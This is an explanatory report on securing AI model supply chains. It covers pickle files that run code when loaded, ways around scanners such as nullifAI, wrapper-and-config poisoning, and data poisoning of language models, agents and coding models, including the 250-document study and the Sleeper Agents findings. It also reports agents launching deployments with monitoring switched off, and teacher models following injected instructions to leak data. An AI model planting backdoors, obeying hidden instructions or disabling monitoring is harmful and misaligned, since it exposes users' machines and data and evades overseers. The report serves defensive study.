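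Two approvals protect little more than one if both approvers rely on the same AI agent's advice. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which 86% of people's choices went to the option their agent was secretly promoting. The agent's influence is the difference between that figure and how often people would have chosen the option anyway. Companies could measure the problem by submitting deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many the approvers reject. American airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to their X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for people who review AI agents' work.

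Logs of who opened or changed what can deter insiders and help investigators afterwards, especially on storage that nobody can overwrite. But if an insider poisons a dataset they maintain, the log entry will look like routine work. Banerjee sees a better chance of catching insiders through employees' conversations with AI agents. An insider who needs an agent's help to plant a loyalty has to describe the task in fairly plain language, and the company can search for such requests. That search would miss an insider who divides the task into innocent-looking pieces or uses an agent outside the company. Some activity may also never be logged, since Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have already launched deployments with monitoring switched off.

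The most thorough check is to rebuild the model independently from its recorded data, code and settings. This would expose an edited checkpoint, a swapped file or code that the insider ran without recording. For a large model, however, a complete record could include the weights, data batch and random seeds at every training step, a record that Banerjee and Aarne expect to overwhelm storage. Companies could at least repeat the final conversion, which takes far less computing than training.

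A rebuild would reproduce a maliciously chosen seed just as it would reproduce poisoned data. Banerjee suggests another use for the recorded data, which is to run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. If the trigger is in the data, the model should react to it. This takes a lot of computation, and it would miss a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the data, such as one an insider added by editing the weights.

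## How does a signed model file run an attacker's code?

An attacker can harm the users of a signed model without changing how the model behaves. Some file formats store instructions alongside the weights, and a computer runs those instructions when it loads the file. The most common of these formats is pickle, which comes with Python, the main programming language for machine learning. PyTorch, the most popular library for developing models, normally saves a model as a pickle inside a ZIP archive.

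### A pickle that prints a word

A pickle is a small program that rebuilds an object. Python's loader runs it one instruction at a time and keeps the intermediate results on a stack, a pile of objects that instructions add to and take from. Most instructions only handle plain data such as numbers and text. According to *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the risky ones import a function or class, call it, or alter an existing object.

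This pickle contains six instructions in 27 bytes, counting the line breaks:

```
cbuiltins
print
(Vhello
tR.
```

| Instruction | What it does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `c` | Imports the function `print` from Python's `builtins` module | `print` |
| `(` | Adds a marker | `print`, marker |
| `V` | Adds the text "hello" | `print`, marker, "hello" |
| `t` | Packs everything above the marker into a set of arguments | `print`, ("hello") |
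| `R` | Calls the function with these arguments and keeps its result | `None`, Python's value for an empty result |
| `.` | Stops and hands the top object to the user's program | Empty |

The word "hello" appears on the screen when the loader reaches `R`, before the file has finished loading and before the user has run a model or typed any input. If the pickle instead imported a function that runs system commands and passed it a command, the computer would run that command with the user's permissions. An attacker can put such a call before the instructions that rebuild a genuine model, so the user still gets a working model.

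Python allows these calls because it cannot rebuild every object from stored values alone. A programmer can give a class a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and its arguments. Python writes both into the pickle, and the loader calls the function to recreate the object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library whose pickles call a function that reads weights from a second file. Python's ordinary loader would also call a function that deletes files if the pickle named one.

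### Signing, verifying and loading it

Suppose a company saves those 27 bytes as `model.pkl` and releases the file with an OMS signature.

1. The signing program hashes the 27 bytes, writes the hash into the manifest and signs the manifest.
2. A user downloads everything, and the verifying program finds that the signature on the manifest is valid.
3. The verifying program hashes the downloaded file. The result matches the manifest, so verification succeeds.
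4. The user's own program loads the file. The loader runs the six instructions, and "hello" appears.

The first three steps treat the file as a string of bytes. Nothing interprets those bytes as instructions until step 4, after verification is over, so steps 1 to 3 would run the same way if the file contained a harmful command.

The call could enter the file before signing by any of the routes in the previous sections. A compromised library on the training machine could add it when the program saves the weights, or an employee could add it when converting the final checkpoint. A company that republishes another developer's pickle without opening it would sign any payload inside it. Loading the pickle and saving it again normally removes the payload, because Python writes new instructions for the objects in memory. But loading it also runs the payload on the company's machine, where it could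 alter other models before their release.

### Malicious files on Hugging Face

The security company JFrog reported in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (February 2024) that it had found about 100 models with harmful code in their files. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% of the flagged models were for PyTorch. The rest were for TensorFlow Keras, another machine-learning library, whose files can contain code in components called Lambda layers.

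JFrog says that its count excludes false alarms, but also that most of the "malicious" payloads came from researchers or bug hunters who wanted to show that they could run code. One payload only opened the calculator on a Mac.

Another model opened a reverse shell, a connection through which someone elsewhere can run commands on the user's computer. The shell connected to an address on a South Korean research network, which again suggests a researcher. JFrog then found the same code, with a different address, in a model from a second account. This model's name resembled the first account's name, and its page told people not to download it. Users reported that another model from the second account had harmed them, and Hugging Face blocked that model. JFrog let the code connect from a decoy computer holding fake secrets, but nobody sent a command before the connection ended a day later. So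 the figure of 100 is better evidence that such files get onto the hub than that criminals were using them.

Later figures are higher. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study in which JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models. Kellas and colleagues cite another study in which the rate of malicious uploads grew fivefold in a year. Some of that growth may come from better detection or more researchers testing the hub.

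In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged as unsafe, and named the technique nullifAI. Both models had a reverse shell at the start of the pickle, followed shortly by an error that made the rest unreadable. A loader runs each instruction as it reads it, so the shell would open before the loader reached the error. The scanner first checked whether the file was valid, and stopped when it was not.

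ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless test file that wrote a line of text to disk. The scanner warned about the intact file. The researchers then inserted one wrong byte just before the end of the file. This time the scanner reported an error but no dangerous function, and Python still wrote the text before it failed. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of the report and corrected the scanner.

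The two models were probably experiments too. Their makers had compressed them in the 7z format instead of ZIP, so PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them, and a victim would have had to unpack them first. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body, files the case under "Trust and Signing" in its catalogue of supply-chain attacks, in an entry titled *nullifAI*. Requiring a signature would have changed little by itself, because the uploaders could have signed their own files and passed every check. A user who accepted only signatures from known publishers would have rejected the files. None of these reports describes a malicious pickle carrying an established publisher's signature.

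### How many models still use pickle?

Kellas and colleagues examined all 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. Of these, 44.9% contained pickle files, and 21% of the models came only as pickles. Repositories with pickles accounted for more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, but this figure overstates the exposure because most of those downloads were from repositories that also offered a safer format.

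Qin and colleagues found a much lower share, 9.3%, in 10,023 equally popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Qin and colleagues counted only new repositories, while Kellas and colleagues included old ones that people still download. Qin and colleagues also checked whether doubtful files were pickles, while Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions. The lower figure probably also reflects a move to safer formats among new models, but it still covers 9,544 files, one of which has 7.2 million downloads a month. The publishers include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the last two are among the few companies that sign models.

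A repository can also contain pickles alongside safer files. When publishers convert a model to a safer format, they often leave the old pickle in the repository for users with older software, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. People who fine-tune a model released in a safe format sometimes add a new pickle containing their training settings. If the publisher signs the whole repository, the signature covers these pickles too.

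### Why scanners miss payloads

Hugging Face checks pickles with PickleScan, an open-source tool, and marks suspicious files as unsafe, but JFrog notes that users can still download them. PickleScan and similar tools read a pickle without running it, list the functions it imports, and compare these with a blocklist of dangerous ones.

Python and its libraries contain so many functions that nobody has a complete list of the ones an attacker could misuse. JFrog's researchers uploaded a test model that ran code through a function missing from the list of forbidden functions, and the model's page showed no warning. An attacker can also use a permitted function to load a second file containing the payload, or to call a forbidden function indirectly.

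A scanner must also read each file exactly as the user's software will. The nullifAI files exploited one difference in how the two read files, and unusual packaging creates others. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on seven malicious files that machine-learning libraries could open, and none of the scanners managed to analyse any of them.

The same researchers found another gap. A pickle can refer to a function by its number in a table that Python maintains, and it can change that table first so that a scanner misidentifies the function. They built two test files that do this. ModelScan reported both as safe. PickleScan flagged them, but only because it did not recognise the module that manages the table.

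Longer blocklists produce more false alarms, because harmless models use some of the same functions as attackers. For example, image-recognition models made with the Ultralytics library call `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name and which an attacker can use to reach a dangerous function. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files in the 2026 sample "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. It had labelled another 2,998, about a third of all files with a scan result, "caution". People who see that many warnings about harmless files will probably start to ignore the warnings.

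Two evaluations measured both kinds of error. Kellas and colleagues used 84 malicious and 252 harmless models in 2025, and Qin and colleagues used 92 malicious and 959 harmless models in 2026. The 2025 evaluation also included restricted loaders, which open the file but import only functions on an approved list.

| Year of test | Tool | Type | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
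|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | ModelScan | Scanner | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| 2025 | ModelTracer | Scanner that runs the file | 47.6% | 0% |
| 2025 | PyTorch weights-only | Restricted loader | 0% | 37.7% |
| 2025 | PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0% | 20.2% |
| 2026 | ModelScan | Scanner | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| 2026 | PickleScan | Scanner | 0% | 28.7% |
| 2026 | Fickling | Scanner | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| 2026 | DITTO | Scanner with a language model | 0% | 0.7% |

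The 2026 percentages leave out files that a scanner could not analyse, which for ModelScan was about a fifth of the collection. PickleScan's 0% understates its misses because it leaves out the seven specially packaged files. The two tests are also not fully independent, since 83 of the 92 malicious models in the second came from the first.

DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, had the best results. It lets the machine-learning library unpack the file as usual, then simulates the pickle's instructions, importing and calling only what is on a permitted list. A language model then uses the resulting record to classify each suspicious function as either helping to rebuild a model or doing something else. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fraction of a second for the other scanners.

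DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model does the judging. It made no errors with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but with GPT-4.1-nano, a small older model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly obvious demonstrations that did no damage. An attacker could also put text into the pickle to persuade the judge that the file is safe. The researchers tried this once and DITTO still caught the payload, but one trial is weak evidence that it would catch attackers who can practice against the tool beforehand.

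### PyTorch's weights-only loading

A restricted loader permits only approved functions, so it does not have to recognise attacks. PyTorch introduced one in 2022, called weights-only mode, which permits a short list of functions that models commonly need. Users had to switch it on themselves until version 2.6 made it the default, a change PyTorch's developers announced in November 2024. Their post, *BC-Breaking Change*, calls ordinary pickle loading inherently unsafe and gives the ByteDance intern's sabotage as a recent example. PyTorch's release notes describe the new default as an important security improvement that breaks compatibility with older code.

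Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, and 15.4% contained at least one model that would not load in weights-only mode. Users can add functions to the permitted list, but they have to decide for themselves which are safe. Some library developers have turned the protection off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this for its models, one of which has over a million downloads, so its users have to rely on scanners again.

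PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues propose, gives each library its own list of permitted functions. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions a genuine model would need, and blocks all others. The analysis takes up to 30 seconds. PickleBall stopped every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 62.3% for weights-only mode. It still blocked 36 of the 51 newer Ultralytics models. An attacker might also be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful, though the researchers knew of no such attack.

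Weights-only mode also had a serious flaw. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands even in this mode, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws. The entry rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The person who reported the flaw noted in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that users had turned to the mode because PyTorch's documentation described it as safe. A question on PyTorch's developer forum suggests that the flaw arose because PyTorch could pass some files to a second loader. One of the changes in version 2.6 stopped this when weights-only mode was on.

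Other projects also relied on this mode for protection. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, had switched to it to fix an earlier vulnerability. Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* reproduces their later warning that the fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6. In January 2026 OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) recorded another flaw in the mode, fixed in PyTorch 2.10, that let a crafted file corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. The same signed file can therefore be harmless on one computer and dangerous on another with older software.

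### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file begins with an index that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. The program that reads the file could still contain a bug, but Kellas and colleagues report that the format has passed independent security audits. GGUF, the common format for quantized copies, also stores data rather than instructions.

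Converting an old model to safetensors requires some care because someone has to load the pickle first. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the security startup HiddenLayer found a way to compromise safetensors using a malicious PyTorch model. A publisher can limit the damage by converting models on an isolated machine that has no access to signing keys or other models.

Safetensors protects only the weights file, and a repository usually contains others. Some models have an architecture that the standard libraries do not include, so their publishers add Python files that define it. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these files only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. Since version 2.11, PyTorch's download function asks for confirmation before it runs code from a repository that is not on its trusted list. But someone who needs the model will usually let the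 code run, and a valid signature may make them more willing to do so.

A model repository can also point to code stored elsewhere. JFrog describes a 2023 flaw in Transformers that let a harmless-looking model run malicious code from a second model on the user's computer. A signature on the first model's repository would not cover the second model's files.

Chat templates are small programs too, and they can contain conditions, such as inserting an extra instruction whenever the user mentions a certain bank. Libraries normally confine templates to handling text, so this one could not run commands on the user's computer, but it would give the model a hidden trigger without changing its weights. Configuration files contain settings instead of code, but someone who edits them can still change how the model picks its words or which other files the software loads.

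### Signing the weights but not the template

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* shows how two such files can work together. One is a wrapper, a script that prepares the model's input and formats its answer, and the other is a configuration file. The attacker hides a marker in the wrapper and writes two hashes into the configuration file, one computed from the marker with a secret key and one from the wrapper's text. Whenever the model answers, the wrapper recomputes both hashes. If they match the stored ones, it adds the attacker's text to the answer.

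Splitting the attack between two files makes it harder to find. The configuration file contains only two hashes, which look like ordinary integrity data, whereas a condition written openly there or a visible trigger in the wrapper would stand out. A reviewer who read the wrapper closely could still notice that it sometimes changes answers. The attack also needs a secret key that is in neither file, and a real attacker might find it hard to get that key onto the computer where the wrapper runs.

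The researchers tried the attack on fifteen language and image models, with a harmless banner as the added text. The condition worked as designed every time, and the banner appeared in 90% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. When they signed the weights but left the wrapper and configuration file unsigned, the banner still appeared in 73% to 82% of answers. The drop is puzzling because checking the weights does not affect the wrapper. The paper attributes missing banners to the formatting, parsing and filtering of answers, which should not depend on a signature. It is safer to assume that partial signing does not stop this attack at all.

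Signing every file stops the attack only if the wrapper was clean when the publisher signed it. Otherwise the signature covers the malicious version. The paper also proposes comparing the wrapper with a trusted copy each time the model runs, but acknowledges that this cannot help if the trusted copy was already malicious. Signing also doesn't protect the many developers who copy their wrapper from a demo or tutorial, because that wrapper was never part of the publisher's signed release.

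Users can avoid all the executable payloads in this section, without having to recognise them, by accepting weights only as safetensors or GGUF and refusing any code that comes with the model. Listing permitted formats is better than listing forbidden file extensions, since Qin and colleagues found that extensions do not reliably show which files are pickles. Templates need a separate review, but most are short enough for a person to read.

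A backdoor that a model learned in training is stored in its weights, which every file format has to preserve. If the company with the poisoned spam filter had released it as safetensors, the file would have contained no code, but messages with the phrase "violet stapler" would still have reached the inbox.

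## How does poisoned training data end up in a signed model?

The company with the "violet stapler" spam filter built it in the usual way, by collecting messages, training the filter on them, testing it and signing it. An attacker who can get a few hundred messages into that collection can plant a backdoor without access to the company's computers, and the company can sign the backdoored filter in good faith.

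### How a trigger becomes a rule

A simple spam filter gives every phrase a weight and adds up the weights of the phrases in a message. Let $x_j$ be 1 if phrase $j$ appears in the message and 0 if it does not, and let $w_j$ be the phrase's weight. The filter estimates the probability that the message is legitimate as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = \sum_j w_j x_j.$$

The training program goes through the messages one at a time. Each has a label $y$, which is 1 for legitimate and 0 for spam. After each message, the program changes every weight by

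$$\Delta w_j = \eta\,(y - p)\,x_j,$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

If a phrase is missing from a message, $x_j$ is 0 and the phrase's weight stays the same. No ordinary message contains "violet stapler", so ordinary messages never change that weight. Every poisoned message raises it, because the label is 1 and $p$ is always below 1. Suppose the other phrases in a typical spam message add up to −4, so its estimated chance of being legitimate is 1.8%. With $\eta = 0.05$, and if the other weights don't change, about 100 poisoned messages raise that estimate to 50% for a spam message that also contains the phrase, and about 270 raise it to 88%. These counts are the same whether the company trained on ten thousand ordinary messages or ten million.

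A language model is more complicated. The same weights help to process every input, so training on clean text can disturb a rule that the model learned from a few poisoned documents. But clean text rarely contains the trigger, so it does not directly teach the model to ignore it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a conditional instruction that the model has learned: when the trigger appears, do what the attacker chose. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the same rule for an AI agent. If $o$ is what the agent observes and $t$ is the trigger, the trained agent behaves as

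$$\pi(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}(o) & \text{if } t \text{ appears in } o,\\ \pi^{*}(o) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the malicious behaviour and $\pi^{*}$ the normal one. Nobody at an honest publisher knows of $t$, so it is missing from the company's tests, and they measure only $\pi^{*}$.

*Poison with Style* (2026) describes an attack on code-completion models in which the trigger is a coding style rather than an odd phrase. A programmer who happens to write in that style could set off the backdoor without the attacker sending anything.

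### Poisoning web-scale datasets

By 2023 researchers had shown many times that a tiny share of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor, but most of them assumed that the attacker could get the examples into the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an attacker could do this when the dataset contains hundreds of millions of items from all over the web.

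The first exploits expired domain names. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses and captions, and everyone who uses one downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the list came out. If a domain has expired, anyone can buy it and decide which pictures its old addresses return. Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets for expired domains that a registrar was offering for sale. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets. The attacker could not have changed the captions, which are part of the published list, but could have picked domains whose captions suited the attack.

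The second way targets datasets that copy a website at regular intervals, such as Wikipedia's official snapshots. Wikipedia's editors undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, so a malicious edit made at a random time would probably be removed before the article is copied. But the snapshot program copies articles in a documented order, so an attacker can predict to the minute when it will reach a given article and edit the article just before then. The malicious edit stays in the snapshot, and in the training data of everyone who uses it, even after editors repair the live article.

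Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. They did not test how much text an attacker would need to affect a large language model.

### The 250-document study

Earlier work on language models usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which becomes a lot of text as models grow. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in October 2025, in what AISI calls the largest study of data poisoning to date.

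Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They used about 20 tokens (the units into which a tokenizer cuts text) of training data per weight, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

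Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. This was meant to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers chose this backdoor because they could measure it straight after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, without first teaching the model to follow instructions. They measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

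With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents it did not succeed. The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, and dividing by the length of each training run gives their share:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share of 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
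| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Poisoned text making up about one in 620,000 training tokens was enough to poison the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the same data would have to place roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues also cite an estimate from Carlini's group that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of DOLMA, a common pretraining dataset. That 0.27% is more than 1,600 times the share that was enough to poison the largest model.

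The result fits the spam filter example, where only messages containing the phrase change the phrase's weight. It is less obvious for a language model. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the dilution.

"Near-constant" is slightly stronger than the main experiment supports, because it tested only three document counts. The true minimum could be 110 documents for one model size and 240 for another. Still, the backdoors took hold at similar points in training across model sizes, especially with 500 documents, so the minimum seems unlikely to rise steeply with size in this range.

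The researchers then tested a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Each example was less effective when many appeared in the same training step, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the rule. The poisoned models rarely reacted to strings that resembled the trigger, so a tester who happened to try a similar string would probably still miss the backdoor.

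Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

### What the 250 documents did not show

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. According to Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, the safety training companies already do can largely fix such backdoors. That is a stronger claim than Souly and colleagues make, since they call the earlier evidence on this point inconclusive.

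The models were also small by current standards, and producing gibberish is easy to learn. Anthropic, quoted in Briefly, says it is unclear how far the trend will hold for larger models, or whether it holds for behaviours such as inserting backdoors into code. The fine-tuning experiments partly resolve the doubt about other behaviours, since a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests is more useful to an attacker than one that produces gibberish. But the attacker in those experiments had access to a much smaller and usually better guarded dataset.

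Getting 250 documents onto the web is easy, but they might not reach the model, because developers filter and deduplicate what they collect, and the gibberish in these documents would be an obvious target for a filter. According to a summary of *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf and colleagues, 2026), the filtering pipelines are built for scale rather than close human review. An attacker might also keep the trigger out of the training data. Souly and colleagues cite 2025 work by Bouaziz and others, who got models to learn a response to a particular prompt without ever including that prompt in the data. Neither searching the data for suspicious phrases nor running all of it through the finished model, as Banerjee suggests, would find such a trigger.

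### Poisoned agents

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so a hundred poisoned examples can make up a noticeable share. To train an AI agent, developers collect traces, which are records of what an agent saw and did at each step of a task, and fine-tune a model to imitate them. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned such traces for two common benchmarks. In τ-Bench, the agent uses software tools to serve an online shop's customers, and in WebArena, it operates websites. The attacker wanted the agent to send private information, or a description of the user's task, to a server the attacker chose.

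In the shop, the researchers put the trigger in a harmless use of a tool, followed immediately by the malicious action. On the web, they hid the trigger in a part of the page that the agent reads but the user cannot see. The table gives their results for poisoning the traces directly. The shop figures are based on about 4,000 clean examples and the web figures on about 45,000.

| Benchmark | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
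|---|---|---|---|
| Shop (τ-Bench) | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Shop (τ-Bench) | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| Shop (τ-Bench) | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| Shop (τ-Bench) | 200 | 5% | 99.7% |
| Web (WebArena) | 225 | 0.5% | Just above 0% |
| Web (WebArena) | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

The attack's success jumped between 80 and 100 poisoned examples, so a data filter that caught a fifth of the 100 could have stopped the attack almost completely. An attacker who expected the filter would add more poisoned examples.

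These counts are close to those of Souly and colleagues, although the models, the behaviour and the stage of training were all different. This gives some independent support for measuring poisoning by the number of examples. It gives weaker support for the claim that the number needed is constant, because Boisvert and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data in the same way. Larger models were no more resistant. With 200 poisoned examples in the shop, the attack worked 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion weights and over 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

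The wording of the trigger mattered more than its length. On the web, a trigger written like ordinary accessibility text worked 98.2% of the time at a 5% poisoning rate, while a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length worked only 8.4%. The triggers that are hardest to spot when reviewing the data by eye, because they look most natural, are therefore also the easiest for a model to learn. The malicious action mattered too. When the researchers had the agent move to the attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks, which a user would soon notice.

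One way attackers can get poisoned traces to a developer is to contribute them to an open dataset that developers trust, according to *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, ServiceNow's own account of the research. Boisvert and colleagues also tested a route that requires no access to any dataset. Many developers save money by having a strong "teacher" model collect the traces automatically. If the teacher visits a web page or uses a tool that the attacker controls, the page or tool may contain instructions to leak data. If the teacher follows them, its action is recorded in a trace, and the smaller model trained on that trace learns to leak data too.

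In the shop, the researchers hid the instructions in the output of a fake compliance-logging tool and obtained 200 poisoned traces. On the web, the traces had to get past one AI model that labelled them and another that judged their quality. The final web dataset had about 54,000 examples, of which 1,242 were poisoned. Training raised the rate at which the smaller models followed the hidden instructions from 17% to 100% in the shop and from 41% to 92% on the web. The trigger was the full text of the instructions, so the attack mostly made the models more likely to follow a particular text, and "backdoor" is a slightly loose term for it.

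A developer would have had little reason to suspect this data, because training on the poisoned traces raised the share of tasks the agent completed in the shop from 23% to 44%.

The researchers tested whether the developer could have screened the traces with any of four guardrail models, which are AI models that check text for harmful content. On the directly poisoned traces, the best of them found fewer than 8% of the poisoned examples. It also flagged more than half of the harmless shop examples, because these contained addresses and credit card numbers. But on the web traces that contained hidden instructions, one guardrail caught 69% with no false alarms. That would still leave more than 370 poisoned traces. In the direct attack on the web, the backdoor began to work at 225 examples and was reliable at 454.

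### Poisoned coding models

People often run the code that coding models write without reading it closely, so a backdoor in such a model can spread into other software. Digital Trends reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, planted a backdoor in an open-weight model. She first fine-tuned the model to use different JavaScript conventions, even when the user told it not to. She then trained it to write code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. Ten poisoned examples were enough for the model to do this reliably. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise.

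Ten examples is far fewer than the other studies used, but the comparison is unreliable because Digital Trends doesn't name the model or the trigger, or give a success rate. The number of times the model was trained on each example also matters, since fine-tuning programs often go through a small dataset repeatedly.

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes fine-tuning five open-weight models with different architectures to add malicious code only when they worked on particular software. He used a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The altered models otherwise behaved normally, so users had no obvious reason to suspect them. Mada works for AISLE, which sells automated code security and so has an interest in the threat looking serious. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026),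 Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents carry out malicious actions, including remote code execution.

Paxton-Fear and Mada both altered a model that somebody else had finished. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that nobody can yet reliably detect tampering in open-weight models. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* fairly replies that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash. A user who insists on the original publisher's signature will therefore reject Mada's models, just as the verifying program rejected the swapped spam filter. This check doesn't protect a company that picks the altered model as its base model, or one whose own fine-tuning data contains the ten examples, because in both cases the company itself signs the file with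 the new hash.

### Does later training remove the backdoor?

Most publishers train a model further between pretraining and signing so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. This training might also remove a backdoor that nobody knows about.

The best-known evidence against relying on this is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Microsoft's summary, the researchers built models that misbehaved only when a particular tag appeared, and several safety training methods failed to remove the behaviour. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors were more likely to persist in large models. They also note that Hubinger's team did not plant the backdoors during pretraining. The paper therefore does not show what would happen to a backdoor that came from 250 web pages.

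Later results are mixed on whether backdoors survive further training. In a 2024 study by Zhang and others, which Souly and colleagues cite, gibberish backdoors planted during pretraining survived two common kinds of later training in models of up to 7 billion weights. Souly's team found that the German-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but three cases were too few for them to say why.

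Boisvert and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data hardly weakened backdoors in agents. They fine-tuned a model that had learned the backdoor from poisoned shop data on up to 5,000 clean examples, 70 from τ-Bench's airline tasks and the rest from a general dataset on using tools. The attack still worked more than 90% of the time on airline tasks. On web tasks, it worked every time, even after fine-tuning on a cleaned version of the poisoned dataset. These results probably overstate how persistent a realistic backdoor would be, because the starting models had learned from data that was 50% poisoned for the shop and 25% for the web, far more than an attacker hoping to go unnoticed would use.

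Another of their experiments started from a more plausible poisoning rate of 5%. The researchers then trained the agent further on 200 clean shop tasks using reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good results instead of giving it examples to copy. Here the reward was for completing the task. After three rounds the agent completed 45% of its tasks, up from 35%, while the attack success rate only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the agent never leaked anything and the reward could not discourage leaking. Even with the trigger present, a reward based only on whether the customer got the right product would not penalise an agent that also sent the customer's address to a stranger.

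Safety training has the same difficulty. It can correct behaviour that shows up during training, but backdoored behaviour usually doesn't show up without the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics*, Vaughan (2026) discusses 115 experiments in which Huang and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from tool-using agents without knowing the trigger, and calls the results encouraging but incomplete. A publisher could also look for the backdoor instead of trying to train it away. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic later identified its own sleeper agents very accurately from activity inside the models, though its researchers had built those backdoors and understood them.

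### What a dataset hash preserves

Carlini and colleagues proposed a simple defence against attackers who buy expired domains. The maintainer of a dataset publishes a hash of every image along with its address, and the user's program discards any download whose hash does not match. Six of the ten datasets in the study now do this. The check also discards harmless images that a website has resized or saved in another format, because these changes alter the hash.

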